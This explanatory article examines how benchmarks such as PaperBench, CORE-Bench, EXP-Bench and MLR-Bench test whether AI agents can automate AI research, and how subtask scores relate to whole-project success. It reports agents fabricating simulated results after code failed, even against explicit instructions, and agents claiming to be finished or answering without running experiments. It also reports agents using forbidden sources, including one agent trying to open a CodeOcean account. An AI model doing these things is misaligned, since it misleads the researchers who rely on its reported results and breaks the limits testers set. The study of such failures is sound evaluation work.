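# Outcome-based and subtask-based evaluations of whether AI agents can automate AI research

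## What would count as automating AI research, and how can it be tested?

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do the work of developing and improving AI systems. It can range from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses and doing everything else herself to a company running teams of AI agents that carry out every step from the idea to the finished result. Leading AI companies are openly aiming for full automation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026).

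Researchers have two main ways to test how close AI systems are to automating AI research. They can split research into pieces and grade a system on each piece, or they can give it a whole problem and judge the result. The results are hard to interpret partly because people use "automating AI research" to mean several different achievements, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

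### What the work consists of

Chan, Padarath and colleagues divide AI research and development (AI R&D) into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas and decide which ones deserve computing time. An idea can be a guess about how a model will behave on a new test, a technique that might raise performance, or a suspected cause of odd behaviour. Second, they design the experiment, which means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Third, they run it. This can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and people have to watch it for signs of failure and intervene during the run. Fourth, they analyse the results, which leads to new ideas and experiments.

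AI systems have not advanced evenly across these stages. Coding agents have improved a lot and developers use them widely, but there is little data on how well AI can manage a training run that has problems. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) also cover software engineering rather than the choice of ideas. Once AI systems write the code, people may spend more of their day checking the design and execution of experiments.

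The systems under test are agents, which are AI models that work through many steps by themselves, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal and the web. To do this, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and keeps it running. Some scaffolds run a single loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Others generate many candidate solutions and build on the promising ones. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran the model Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with a Linux machine, helper agents, a research log and live readings of the remaining money and time. They had dropped an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, after a pilot because it could not use OpenClaw effectively. That is weak evidence about what GPT-5.3 Codex could do in another scaffold. Every score in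 this field needs the same caution, because it measures a model and a scaffold together.

### Three different claims

The claim that AI can automate AI research may mean that an agent can do a specific research task, such as debugging a training script, that an agent can carry a project from a question to a finding, or that AI progress as a whole speeds up. These claims need different evidence, and evidence for one supports the others less than it seems to.

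Researchers disagree about whether an AI system that succeeds at research subtasks could significantly automate AI R&D. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, by the research institute Epoch AI, collected researchers' predictions about existing tests of implementing and debugging experiments. Six participants predicted that a system able to solve those tests could significantly automate AI R&D, and some described their work in ways that suggested it might take over half of their hours. Two were more sceptical, saying that R&D relies on harder, more open-ended tasks. One participant cautioned that the effect on research could be much greater or much smaller than the share of working time that agents take over.

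Failure at whole projects doesn't show that AI progress has stalled, either. Daniel Paleka, in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, argues that companies can gain a great deal by shortening their researchers' feedback loops. Agents turn instructions into code, run experiments, look for bugs and flag anomalies in the data, while people still supply the taste and ideas. Companies can train agents directly on these tasks, either because the tasks yield many examples with clear scores or because staff already do them on a computer and leave a record to imitate. Paleka also thinks that big projects contain much "dark matter", or work that fits no category of task. This makes his title seem too strong, because if agents never learn to do that work, people will still have to, and their pace may limit overall progress.

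Success on research projects also doesn't guarantee faster progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list four frictions that work against acceleration. First, ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate each other's efforts. Second, experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Third, some tasks may resist automation. Fourth, some processes take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more.

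### Why the answer matters

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on whether AI can automate AI research. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and gives AI that speeds up AI research as an example of what could cause acceleration. This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, but some people use the term for any feedback at all and others only for growth that runs without human help. Two researchers at METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, therefore avoid it as a technical term and ask how strong the feedback is. They consider the most uncertain link to be how much algorithmic progress would speed up as models become more capable.

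Chan, Winter and colleagues work through the case in which agents do all of the research. Let $A$ stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose that the effective number of automated researchers grows in proportion to $A$. Leaving aside limits on compute and data, the growth rate of $A$ is then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\lambda$ describes how much additional research labour adds to progress, and $\beta$ describes how fast new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, in other words if the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1. From historical data on three subfields of AI research, Ho and Whitfill arrived at central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. For two of the three, however, the 90% interval reaches below 1, where progress would fade. More to the point here, the equation starts from full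 automation, and whether agents can get that far is what the evaluations have to find out.

Chan, Winter and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which agents handle months-long R&D projects by mid-2028. The extrapolations use METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a human. The time horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. But Paleka notes that it concerns software engineering. Extending the trend to research assumes that a research project resembles a very long software task, and much of the disagreement over evaluations is about that assumption.

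Developers have a more immediate reason to care, because some of them tie safeguards to what their models can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI wrote the framework with AI self-improvement in mind, among other capabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

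### Two labels, four kinds of test

A subtask-based evaluation scores pieces of research against criteria that the testers fix in advance, and then usually combines the scores. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks at a computer's command line, has a typical formula. A grading program gives each subtask $k$ a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1, each subtask has a weight $w_k$, and the overall score is the weighted average:

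$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Subtask-based evaluations give partial credit, which shows how far an agent got on a problem it could not finish. The score depends on the weights. An agent that passes three preparatory subtasks and fails the final one scores 0.75 if all four have equal weight, but 0.5 if the final subtask has three times the weight of each of the others. In AI research, the subtasks can be very small. *EXP-Bench* (2025) has 461 research tasks from 51 papers, with 12,737 separately gradable subtasks, or about 28 per task. PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate published papers, is another well-known test of this type.

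An outcome-based evaluation gives the agent a whole problem and scores only the final result, so it provides no fine-grained information about individual steps. This limitation was one motivation for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer.

The labels "outcome-based" and "subtask-based" blur two separate choices. Testers choose whether to give the agent a piece of the research or the whole project, and whether to define success in advance or have someone judge it afterwards. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, for example, gives the agent an entire workflow but grades it by subtasks. "Outcome-based" covers both a program that compares the agent's final files with reference files and an expert who reads a research paper and decides whether it is good.

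| | Testers fix success in advance | Someone judges success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gets a piece** | Wen and colleagues: predict which of two research ideas will do better on benchmarks | METR's *Research Update* (2025): write code for a real open-source project, which reviewers check for usability |
| **Agent gets a whole project** | *ResearchGym* (2026): devise and test a method that improves on given baseline scores | Kirgis and colleagues: answer the research question of an unpublished paper, whose authors grade the result |

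The idea-prediction test covers only how well a system chooses between ideas. The right answer is the idea that did better in the benchmark results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues report that AI systems beat human experts at this test in some cases.

METR tested agents on ordinary software, which is only a stand-in for a piece of AI research, but the results show why it matters when the work is judged. On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, early-2025 agents often wrote code that worked correctly but couldn't easily be used as it was, because it had too few tests, broke formatting rules or was of poor general quality. METR concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how useful agents are in practice.

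In *ResearchGym*, the agent receives starter code, a research goal and baseline scores, and must come up with an idea and carry out the experiments on a single graphics processor (GPU) in about 24 hours. The benchmark runs the agent's code and scores it on a metric from the paper the task is based on, with that paper's solution as a soft upper bound. RE-Bench, in which METR compares agents with human experts under equal conditions, belongs in the same cell of the table. The tests by Kirgis and colleagues are called shadow evaluations because the agent works on the same question as a paper's authors without seeing their paper.

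### One question tested four ways

Suppose a team has a new rule for filtering training data, the text from which a language model learns. The rule discards every web page on which more than a fifth of the sentences are repeats. The obvious way to test whether it improves a small language model is to train one copy on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, with equal amounts of text and the same settings, and compare their errors on text that neither has seen.

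To test one part of this work against a success criterion fixed in advance, the team gives the agent the rule and asks for code that applies it. The team has already sorted 1,000 pages by hand, and a program counts how many the agent's filter sorts the same way. The test costs little to run, and anyone can repeat it. But an agent can sort all 1,000 pages correctly even if the rule doesn't improve the model, and the test doesn't show whether the agent would have thought of the rule or remembered to give both models equal amounts of text.

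Suppose a researcher on the team reads the same code and decides whether to use it. She may well reject a filter that sorted every page correctly, because it would take a month to process the full collection or because none of her colleagues can understand the code. Her verdict better reflects what the team cares about, but it takes her an afternoon, another reader might disagree, and she is still judging a filter rather than an experiment.

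Alternatively, the team can give the agent the whole project and score it on the final result. The agent gets the raw text, a training program, a GPU for a day and an instruction to make the model's error on unseen text as low as possible. It could get full marks by adjusting the size of the steps in which the model learns, without touching the filter, which would leave the question about filtering unanswered. The opposite case is in a way worse, because if the rule is useless, an agent that shows this with a careful experiment gets no more credit than one that achieved nothing.

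Finally, the team can give the agent the question itself, with a week and a budget, and have experts on data filtering read the paper it writes. The experts can check whether the comparison was fair, whether the gap between the models is bigger than the gap between two runs of the same model, and whether the result matters. They can also give credit for a convincing negative result. However, this kind of evaluation is harder to scale and somewhat less objective. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because in-depth grading took experts days, and their graders had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have biased their view of a different approach. If the experts reject a paper, someone still has to read the agent's logs to find out whether the filter code or the reasoning was at fault.

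Even after running all four tests, the team might not know whether agents would help it finish its next filter sooner. An agent might save a week of coding even if it fails at the whole project, and if it succeeds, everyone might still be waiting for the same GPUs. To find out, the team would have to measure its own work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose comparing people, agents and mixed teams on the same research tasks, and tracking how researchers inside AI companies spend their time.

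## How is AI research turned into graded subtasks?

To grade research by subtask, testers first need a list of subtasks. They can interview researchers about their work, or take a finished paper and work out the steps it required. Interviews show which tasks matter and roughly how long they take, but they don't provide correct answers to grade against. Published papers do, which is the main advantage of benchmarks such as PaperBench and CORE-Bench.

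### What researchers say about their work

David Owen interviewed eight researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, and Epoch AI published the interviews in 2024. The researchers described much the same cycle of work as Chan, Padarath and colleagues did. Six of the eight stressed planning and hypotheses, but they said this took less time than writing and debugging code, which stayed central to their work even as they became more senior.

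Owen also showed them sample tasks from evaluations that were then in development. In one, an agent gets the code and trained weights of a language model. It has to replace the model's attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, with a sparse version that skips most of these comparisons, then train the changed model a little further and measure its performance. In another, the agent has to debug a program in which operations running at the same time on a GPU conflict.

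The researchers valued these tasks very differently. One had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention and thought an agent able to do the first task would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". So any fixed weight for a subtask will misrepresent its value to some researchers' projects.

The interviews in *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) also gave a reason to grade the steps as well as the result. One participant noted that if an agent implements a method and reports that it failed, the method may not work or the agent may have made a mistake. The paper also collects suggestions for improving the tests, such as measuring agents' reliability more finely.

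### Taking a paper apart

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI benchmark built from 20 machine-learning papers. The agent receives a paper and has to write code from scratch that reproduces its experimental results, without looking at the original code.

The team started from papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning had singled out for presentation. A language model first removed papers that had no substantial experiment, were too vague to replicate from the text, or needed several machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. The team then read a random selection of the remaining papers and contacted 42 authors, of whom 20 agreed to help. These filters keep replication affordable, but they also exclude large training runs, which are among the parts of AI research with the least evidence about agents.

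For each of the 20 papers, the team wrote a rubric in the form of a tree. The top of the tree is the statement that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The branches below it cover the individual contributions and split into narrower requirements, until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. These lowest requirements are the rubric items, and the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 in total.

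Two engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors corrected and approved it. The author also cleared up vague points in the paper, and the agent gets these clarifications along with the paper. The agent never sees the rubric, so it has to work out what needs replicating.

Each item belongs to one of three types. A code item requires a correct implementation. In a reinforcement learning paper, for example, one item requires a network that rescales the reward to between 0 and 1 and sorts it into 32 bins. An execution item requires that a particular step ran, such as the evaluation of a method on every model and dataset in one of the paper's tables. A result item requires the outcome to agree with the paper, for example that removing one component of the method lowers performance.

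Result items alone would be enough to define a replication, but an agent that did most of the work but got no final result would then score zero. Grading only the code would be too lenient, because nobody can reliably tell whether a large program is correct without running it. Most rubric items grade intermediate steps. The team's figures for the 20 papers add up to 3,674 code items, 4,076 execution items and only 566 result items, about 7% of the total.

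When the agent finishes, the testers copy its code to a fresh machine and run a single script that the agent has to provide. This lets them distinguish results that the code produces from numbers that the agent just wrote into a file. If the script is missing, the agent fails every execution and result item.

### From passed items to a score

A rubric item scores 1 if the agent passes it and 0 if it doesn't. Every requirement higher up the tree gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, by the same formula as in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*. Starace and colleagues set the weights by hand according to each requirement's importance, which may differ from its difficulty. The top score is the paper's replication score, and the benchmark score is the average over all 20 papers.

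Suppose the team with the rule for filtering repetitive web pages has published its finding, and an agent has to replicate it. A small rubric might have three branches, with weights of 1 for the filter, 2 for the experiment and 3 for the result. Items within each branch have equal weight.

| Branch | Rubric item | Passed? | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (weight 1) | The code finds repeated sentences | Yes | 1/12 |
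| Filter (weight 1) | The code discards pages with more than a fifth repeated | Yes | 1/12 |
| Experiment (weight 2) | The code gives both models equal amounts of text | Yes | 1/6 |
| Experiment (weight 2) | Both models have finished training and their errors are on record | No | 1/6 |
| Result (weight 3) | The model trained on filtered text makes fewer errors | No | 1/2 |

The filter branch scores 1, the experiment branch 0.5 and the result branch 0. The replication score is therefore

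$$\frac{1\times 1+2\times 0.5+3\times 0}{1+2+3}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

The agent passed three of the five items but scores 33% rather than 60%, because half of the total depends on a result it never produced. If the rubric's writers split the filter branch into 50 items, the branch would still count for a sixth of the total. Papers also count equally, even though the longest PaperBench rubric has 1,963 items and the shortest has 69, so the total of 8,316 items is a poor guide to how much evidence is behind the average.

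The formula also treats the items as independent, even though nobody can compare the two models before training them. The PaperBench rubrics list earlier steps before later ones but don't specify which items depend on which. Starace and colleagues suggest adding these links in future. A high average score doesn't establish that the project as a whole would succeed.

### How accurate is the AI judge?

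Expert graders needed tens of hours for a single submission, so Starace and colleagues used a language model as an AI judge for most of the grading. For each item, the judge receives the paper, the requirement, some neighbouring parts of the rubric and the relevant files. If the code is too long, the judge ranks the files by relevance and receives only the top ten. It then explains its reasoning and passes or fails the item.

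The team checked the judge by grading partial replications of five papers by hand and comparing the verdicts item by item. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were deserved with the share of deserved passes it found. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 at about $66 per submission, while the larger o1 scored 0.84 at $830.

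The judge did best on result items, with an F1 score of 0.94, and worst on code items, with 0.72. The agents of the time earned nearly all their points on code items, so the published scores depend mostly on the judge's least reliable verdicts.

Overall, the judge disagreed with the human graders on about one item in six. Errors in opposite directions don't always cancel out in a total score. If a judge wrongly passed 17% of the bad items and wrongly failed 17% of the good ones, a submission that deserved 20% would get about 30%, and one that deserved 90% would get about 76%. The real judge's error rate must vary between submissions, because the weakest agents scored only 3 or 4%, and those error rates would have given them at least 17%. A check on five partial replications from early 2025 therefore doesn't show how well the judge would grade much better ones. Starace and colleagues also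 didn't test the judge with submissions designed to fool it, leaving that to later work.

### What agents and people scored in early 2025

Given a simple scaffold and up to 12 hours per paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, averaging 21.0%. The model o1 averaged 13.2%, and the other four models scored below 10%. Most models stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues then tried a scaffold that removed the option to stop and prompted the model to work one step at a time. Under this scaffold, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%.

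The human baseline came from eight people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning. Each of four papers was attempted by three of them, and the best attempt on each paper continued for up to four weeks of part-time work. On three of these papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead in the early hours, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

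The scores by type of item show where the agents fell short.

| | Code items | Execution items | Result items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple scaffold | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, step-by-step scaffold | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, step-by-step scaffold, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best human attempts, three papers only | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The agents could write a lot of plausible code, but they rarely got it to run and produce the paper's results. Their scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, although the testers allowed 12 hours. Trained human researchers matched less than a tenth of the results in 48 hours, so a score well below 100% can still be respectable.

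All of these scores come from models that companies have since replaced several times, so they don't show what agents can do today. Scores from later work may not be comparable with them. Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code items and never runs the code. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a reduced set of papers from this version and gave agents one hour. Starace and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between o1's scores on the two versions, so a good Code-Dev score is weak evidence that an agent can replicate a paper's results.

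### CORE-Bench and the road to saturation

*CORE-Bench* covers one step of research, reproducing a published study's results by rerunning its code and data. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) chose 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science from CodeOcean, a website where researchers deposit code and data in a form that others can run. They picked papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes, needed only a simple command and gave nearly the same results each time. They set aside 45 of the papers for testing.

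For every paper, the team wrote questions that an agent can answer only by running the code, such as what accuracy a neural network reaches after ten rounds of training. Where results vary by chance, the team ran the code three times and accepted any answer within the likely range estimated from those runs. An agent passes only if it answers every question about a paper correctly, whereas PaperBench gives partial credit within a paper.

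The design can still show which step fails, because the same questions come at three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers there. At the medium level, it gets instructions for setting up the right software automatically. At the hard level, it gets the code, the data and a README file, and has to install everything itself. The best agent in 2024, GPT-4o in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, scored 60%, 58% and 21% on the three levels respectively, so nearly all of the drop came when it had to install the software itself. Agents often got stuck repeatedly trying to install the same library, and raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task helped only slightly.

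Scores on the hard level rose slowly at first. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents across many benchmarks, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 35.6% and GPT-5 at 26.7%, both with CORE-Agent. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent and 33% with a general-purpose scaffold, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Nicholas Carlini then submitted the same model in a scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it scored 78%, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page. The score rose further when the benchmark's maintainers corrected some grading errors by hand. On 3 December 2025, Kapoor announced the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

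Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents this rise, from roughly 20% to saturation in fifteen months, as evidence of how fast AI systems are improving. That is fair if "AI systems" means models and scaffolds together, but the jump from 42% to 78% happened without a change of model. In the last weeks before saturation, the benchmark underestimated what the model could do because the testers were running it in the wrong scaffold.

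### What CORE-Bench still showed after saturation

Researchers usually replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead kept using CORE-Bench and read the agents' logs. They found 15 errors in the tasks, such as wrong reference answers and unsolvable questions. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, where an agent could, for example, read the answer from an existing file instead of running the code. These flaws had gone unnoticed because weaker agents failed before reaching them.

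The benchmark remained saturated after the corrections. Claude Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent solved all 39 tasks in the repaired set, and several other agents solved all but one. Scores were also high on 19 additional tasks, most of them from engineering and physics, fields the original benchmark didn't cover. Even the weakest of the 12 agents tested on these scored 84%.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) raises the more serious objection that CORE-Bench draws its papers from CodeOcean, where projects are already likely to be reproducible. Siegel and colleagues chose CodeOcean deliberately, because they wanted to test agents rather than papers and needed to know that each task had a solution. As a result, saturation shows only that agents can rerun code that is known to work. In ordinary research, a rerun may fail because of a fault in the paper, and CORE-Bench doesn't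 test whether an agent can recognise that.

Even with accuracy at its ceiling, Nadgir and colleagues found large differences between agents. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the repaired tasks in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51% in CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, so its weaknesses depended on the scaffold. In the logs, agents that found and repaired the cause of a fault in the code succeeded 95% of the time, while those that abandoned the original code and wrote their own succeeded 68% of the time. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, so it probably isn't just because agents rewrite the code when a task is harder.

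The agents were poor judges of their own work. They passed 93% of repeated runs, but their stated confidence averaged 32% and was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who delegates reruns to such an agent therefore can't use its stated confidence to decide which results to check.

Finally, Nadgir and colleagues measured whether the skill saves people time. Five of them reproduced results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. Working without an agent took 2.11 times as long, and the true difference is probably larger, because five of the unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it. However, the participants were also the study's authors, and they had no independent way to verify that the reproduced results were correct.

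### What the method gains and what it costs

Partial credit is most useful while agents still fail at the whole task. If PaperBench had counted only complete replications, every model in early 2025 would have scored zero. The item scores ranged from 3% to 24% and showed that getting code to run was the obstacle. Partial scores matter to developers who tie safeguards to capabilities, because these developers need some warning before an agent can do the entire job. Starace and colleagues proposed the benchmark as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

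Agents' scores can vary widely between runs, so tests need to be repeated, and automatic grading also makes this practical. On one PaperBench paper, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three runs with the same scaffold. CORE-Bench is fast and cheap enough to repeat often. Siegel and colleagues ran all 270 tasks in parallel in a little over two hours, when running them one at a time could have taken 20 days. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that GPT-5's run on the 45 hard tasks cost $32. PaperBench is much more expensive. Running o1 once on its 20 papers cost about $8,000, plus about $1,300 for the AI judge.

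Writing the rubrics takes more effort than any other part of PaperBench. Each one took many tens of hours over several weeks, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to write them well. The models of early 2025 couldn't produce a reliable rubric on their own. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) has since automated this step in a system that replicates papers and tries to improve on their results. One of the system's eight agents turns each paper into a tree of requirements. The system uses these rubrics to guide its own work. Rubrics for comparing agents would need to be more accurate, because a mistake in the rubric would count against an agent that was right. Both human and machine rubric writers also still need a finished paper to work from. The rubric therefore benefits from hindsight that the original researchers didn't have, and no such paper exists for a problem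 that nobody has solved.

Another drawback of using published papers is that the answers are public, so an agent can look them up during the test. Starace and colleagues found 10 cases in 646 runs where agents had used forbidden sources, such as the authors' code, and set those scores to zero. Siegel and colleagues blocked access to CodeOcean after one agent tried to create an account there. Answers that a model learned in training are harder to deal with. The authors' code is online for almost all the PaperBench papers. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent to have affected the models of early 2025, but expected that later models might have learned the solutions. The papers date from 2024, so a high score from a model trained in 2026 could partly reflect memory. Testers can switch to newer papers, but then they have to find willing authors and write new rubrics.

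## Does a high subtask score mean the whole project succeeds?

PaperBench and many similar tests report an average of item scores, but a team that wants to hand a project to an agent cares about the chance that every necessary step succeeds in the same attempt. That chance can be far below the average, and it can't be calculated from the average alone.

### Averages and complete successes

Suppose a project has ten necessary steps and an agent completes each one with a probability of 90%. Its average step score is 90%. If a failure at one step has no bearing on the others, the chance that all ten succeed is

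$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35.$$

The same agent would finish a smaller share of longer projects. If each project had 28 steps, the average number of subtasks in an EXP-Bench task, it would finish about 5%. To finish half, it would need to complete each step about 97.6% of the time.

Success on one step may not be independent of success on the others, so agents with the same average subtask score can finish different numbers of projects. For example, two agents could each attempt ten projects of ten steps and complete 90% of the steps. One might finish nine projects and complete no steps of the tenth, while the other completes nine steps of every project and finishes none.

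Failures probably cluster to some extent. An agent that doesn't understand a software library will fail at several steps that use it, and some projects are harder than others. For a given average success rate per step, clustering raises the share of projects the agent completes, because more of the failures fall in projects that would have failed anyway. Suppose each project has ten steps, and the agent succeeds at 99% of steps in the easy half of projects and 81% in the hard half. The average is still 90%, but the agent finishes 51% of projects, rather than the 35% it would finish if every step had a 90% chance of success.

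Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent notices every failure and makes one fresh attempt, a step fails only when both attempts fail, so the success rate per step rises from 90% to $1-0.1^2=0.99$. All ten steps then succeed about 90% of the time. But this depends heavily on noticing failures. An agent that notices only half of them gets each step right 94.5% of the time and finishes 57% of projects. The CORE-Bench results are not encouraging on this point, because the agents' stated confidence was unreliable. The second attempt also has to differ from the first. An agent that retries a library installation in the same way will usually get the same error.

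| Ten necessary steps | Average step score | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every project fails at exactly one step | 90% | 0% |
| Failures are independent | 90% | 35% |
| Half the projects are easy, half are hard | 90% | 51% |
| All failures fall in the same tenth of projects | 90% | 90% |
| Independent failures, agent notices half and retries once | 94.5% | 57% |
| Independent failures, agent notices all and retries once | 99% | 90% |

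Small improvements on each step can greatly improve an agent's chance of completing the whole project. If failures are independent, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate for a ten-step project from 35% to 60%. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues note in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) that slight improvements in an agent's error rate can therefore look like a new ability appearing suddenly. So agents may be closer to completing whole projects than a very low success rate suggests.

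### When every part has to be right

*EXP-Bench* provides the best direct comparison, scoring the same attempts both by subtask and as a whole. Each task gives the agent a research question from a published paper, an outline of the method, and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. The agent has up to 40 minutes to design an experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. An AI judge, o3-mini, compares the design, code and conclusion with the original ones. A separate program then runs the agent's code in a clean environment.

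In its summary, *EXP-Bench* reports scores of 20–35% on individual aspects such as design or code, but a success rate of 0.5% for complete, executable experiments. The two best agents, which used a scaffold called OpenHands, had some individual scores below 20%.

| | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Share of design criteria met | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| Share of required code components present | 20.3% | 35.0% |
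| Conclusion correct | 21.0% | 13.4% |
| Code runs and produces the expected output | 15.0% | 33.2% |
| Design, code and conclusion all correct | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| All correct, and the code runs | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Multiplying the first three scores gives 0.8% for each model, close to the observed 1.4% and 0.7%. That looks like what independent failures would produce, but the comparison is rough. The design and code scores are average shares of criteria met, and the share of tasks with a perfect design or perfect code will be lower. The successes are also very few, about six of 461 tasks for the 1.4% rate and about three for the 0.7% rate. For the last row, the testers ran the code on only some of the tasks, and the figures represent two complete experiments out of 420 for o3-mini and one out of 235 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These counts show that the agents almost never finished, but they are too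 small to show which model was better.

Most of the drop in scores came before the final check, which was whether the code ran. On the tasks where the testers ran the code, the average pass rate across all agents was 20.6% when an attempt only had to avoid forbidden behaviour, such as opening the original paper or inventing data. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, to 0.4% when the code had to be correct too, and to 0.2% when the code also had to run.

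Partial credit is also a poor measure of how close an agent was to finishing. Agents in OpenHands often gave plausible answers without running the experiment and still got points for design and code. An agent can also reach a correct conclusion without a valid experiment to support it, or write a mock program that runs without errors. The testers found that scores for conclusions and for running without errors varied a lot, while combined scores, such as for correct code that also runs, were more stable.

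All of the models date from early 2025 or before. The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), but with the same headline figures. Small gains at each step can raise the rate of complete success quickly, so 0.5% is not a sensible estimate for today's agents. Complete success is still hard on more demanding projects, though. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine frontier agents wrote 135 papers, and none of the papers met every condition set for them.

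### Faults that surface at a later stage

In the arithmetic above, each step either succeeds or fails, and a grader can see which. But in research, work may look good to a grader who reads it by itself and still turn out to be useless to the next stage. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this because it scores both single stages and complete papers.

The 201 tasks come from workshops at three large machine-learning conferences. Each task is only a workshop's description of its topics, so the agent has to find its own research question. It then develops an idea, writes a proposal, runs experiments and writes a paper. When the testers grade one of these four stages separately, they give the agent outputs from earlier stages, which another model may have produced. In the test of the whole process, the agent has to work from its own earlier outputs. Two AI judges,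 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, give scores from 1 to 10, and a paper needs a 6 to count as acceptable.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 7.96 for ideas, 8.04 for proposals and 6.50 for writing up experiments it was given. Its complete papers averaged only 4.70, which was still the highest of the three models tested. o4-mini averaged 3.95 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.75. The complete papers scored above 7 for clarity but around 4 or lower for soundness. The comparison between stages isn't exact, because the ideas and proposals cover all 201 tasks and the complete papers only ten, and the judges apply different criteria at each stage.

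Much of the fall comes from the experiments. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried them out for all three models, and in 8 of 10 tasks it reported results that rested on synthetic or placeholder data. The often-quoted figure of 80% comes from this result, so it describes one coding agent on ten tasks. In a case that Chen and colleagues traced through the logs, the program failed to run and the agent generated simulated results instead. Agents still did this when their instructions explicitly forbade it.

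Fabrication makes retries less useful, because a retry helps only if a failure leads to another attempt, or at least to an error report. Here the agent responded to the failure by inventing numbers, and the next stage wrote them up as findings. Writing well can't fix this, even if the model scores highly on a writing test that starts from a finished set of results.

What the graders can see also matters. The human reviewers mostly read the papers and caught numbers that made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 where random choice should have given about 0.5. The AI judges could also inspect the code and logs, and they found more cases. A reader who sees only the paper might miss a made-up result with a believable value.

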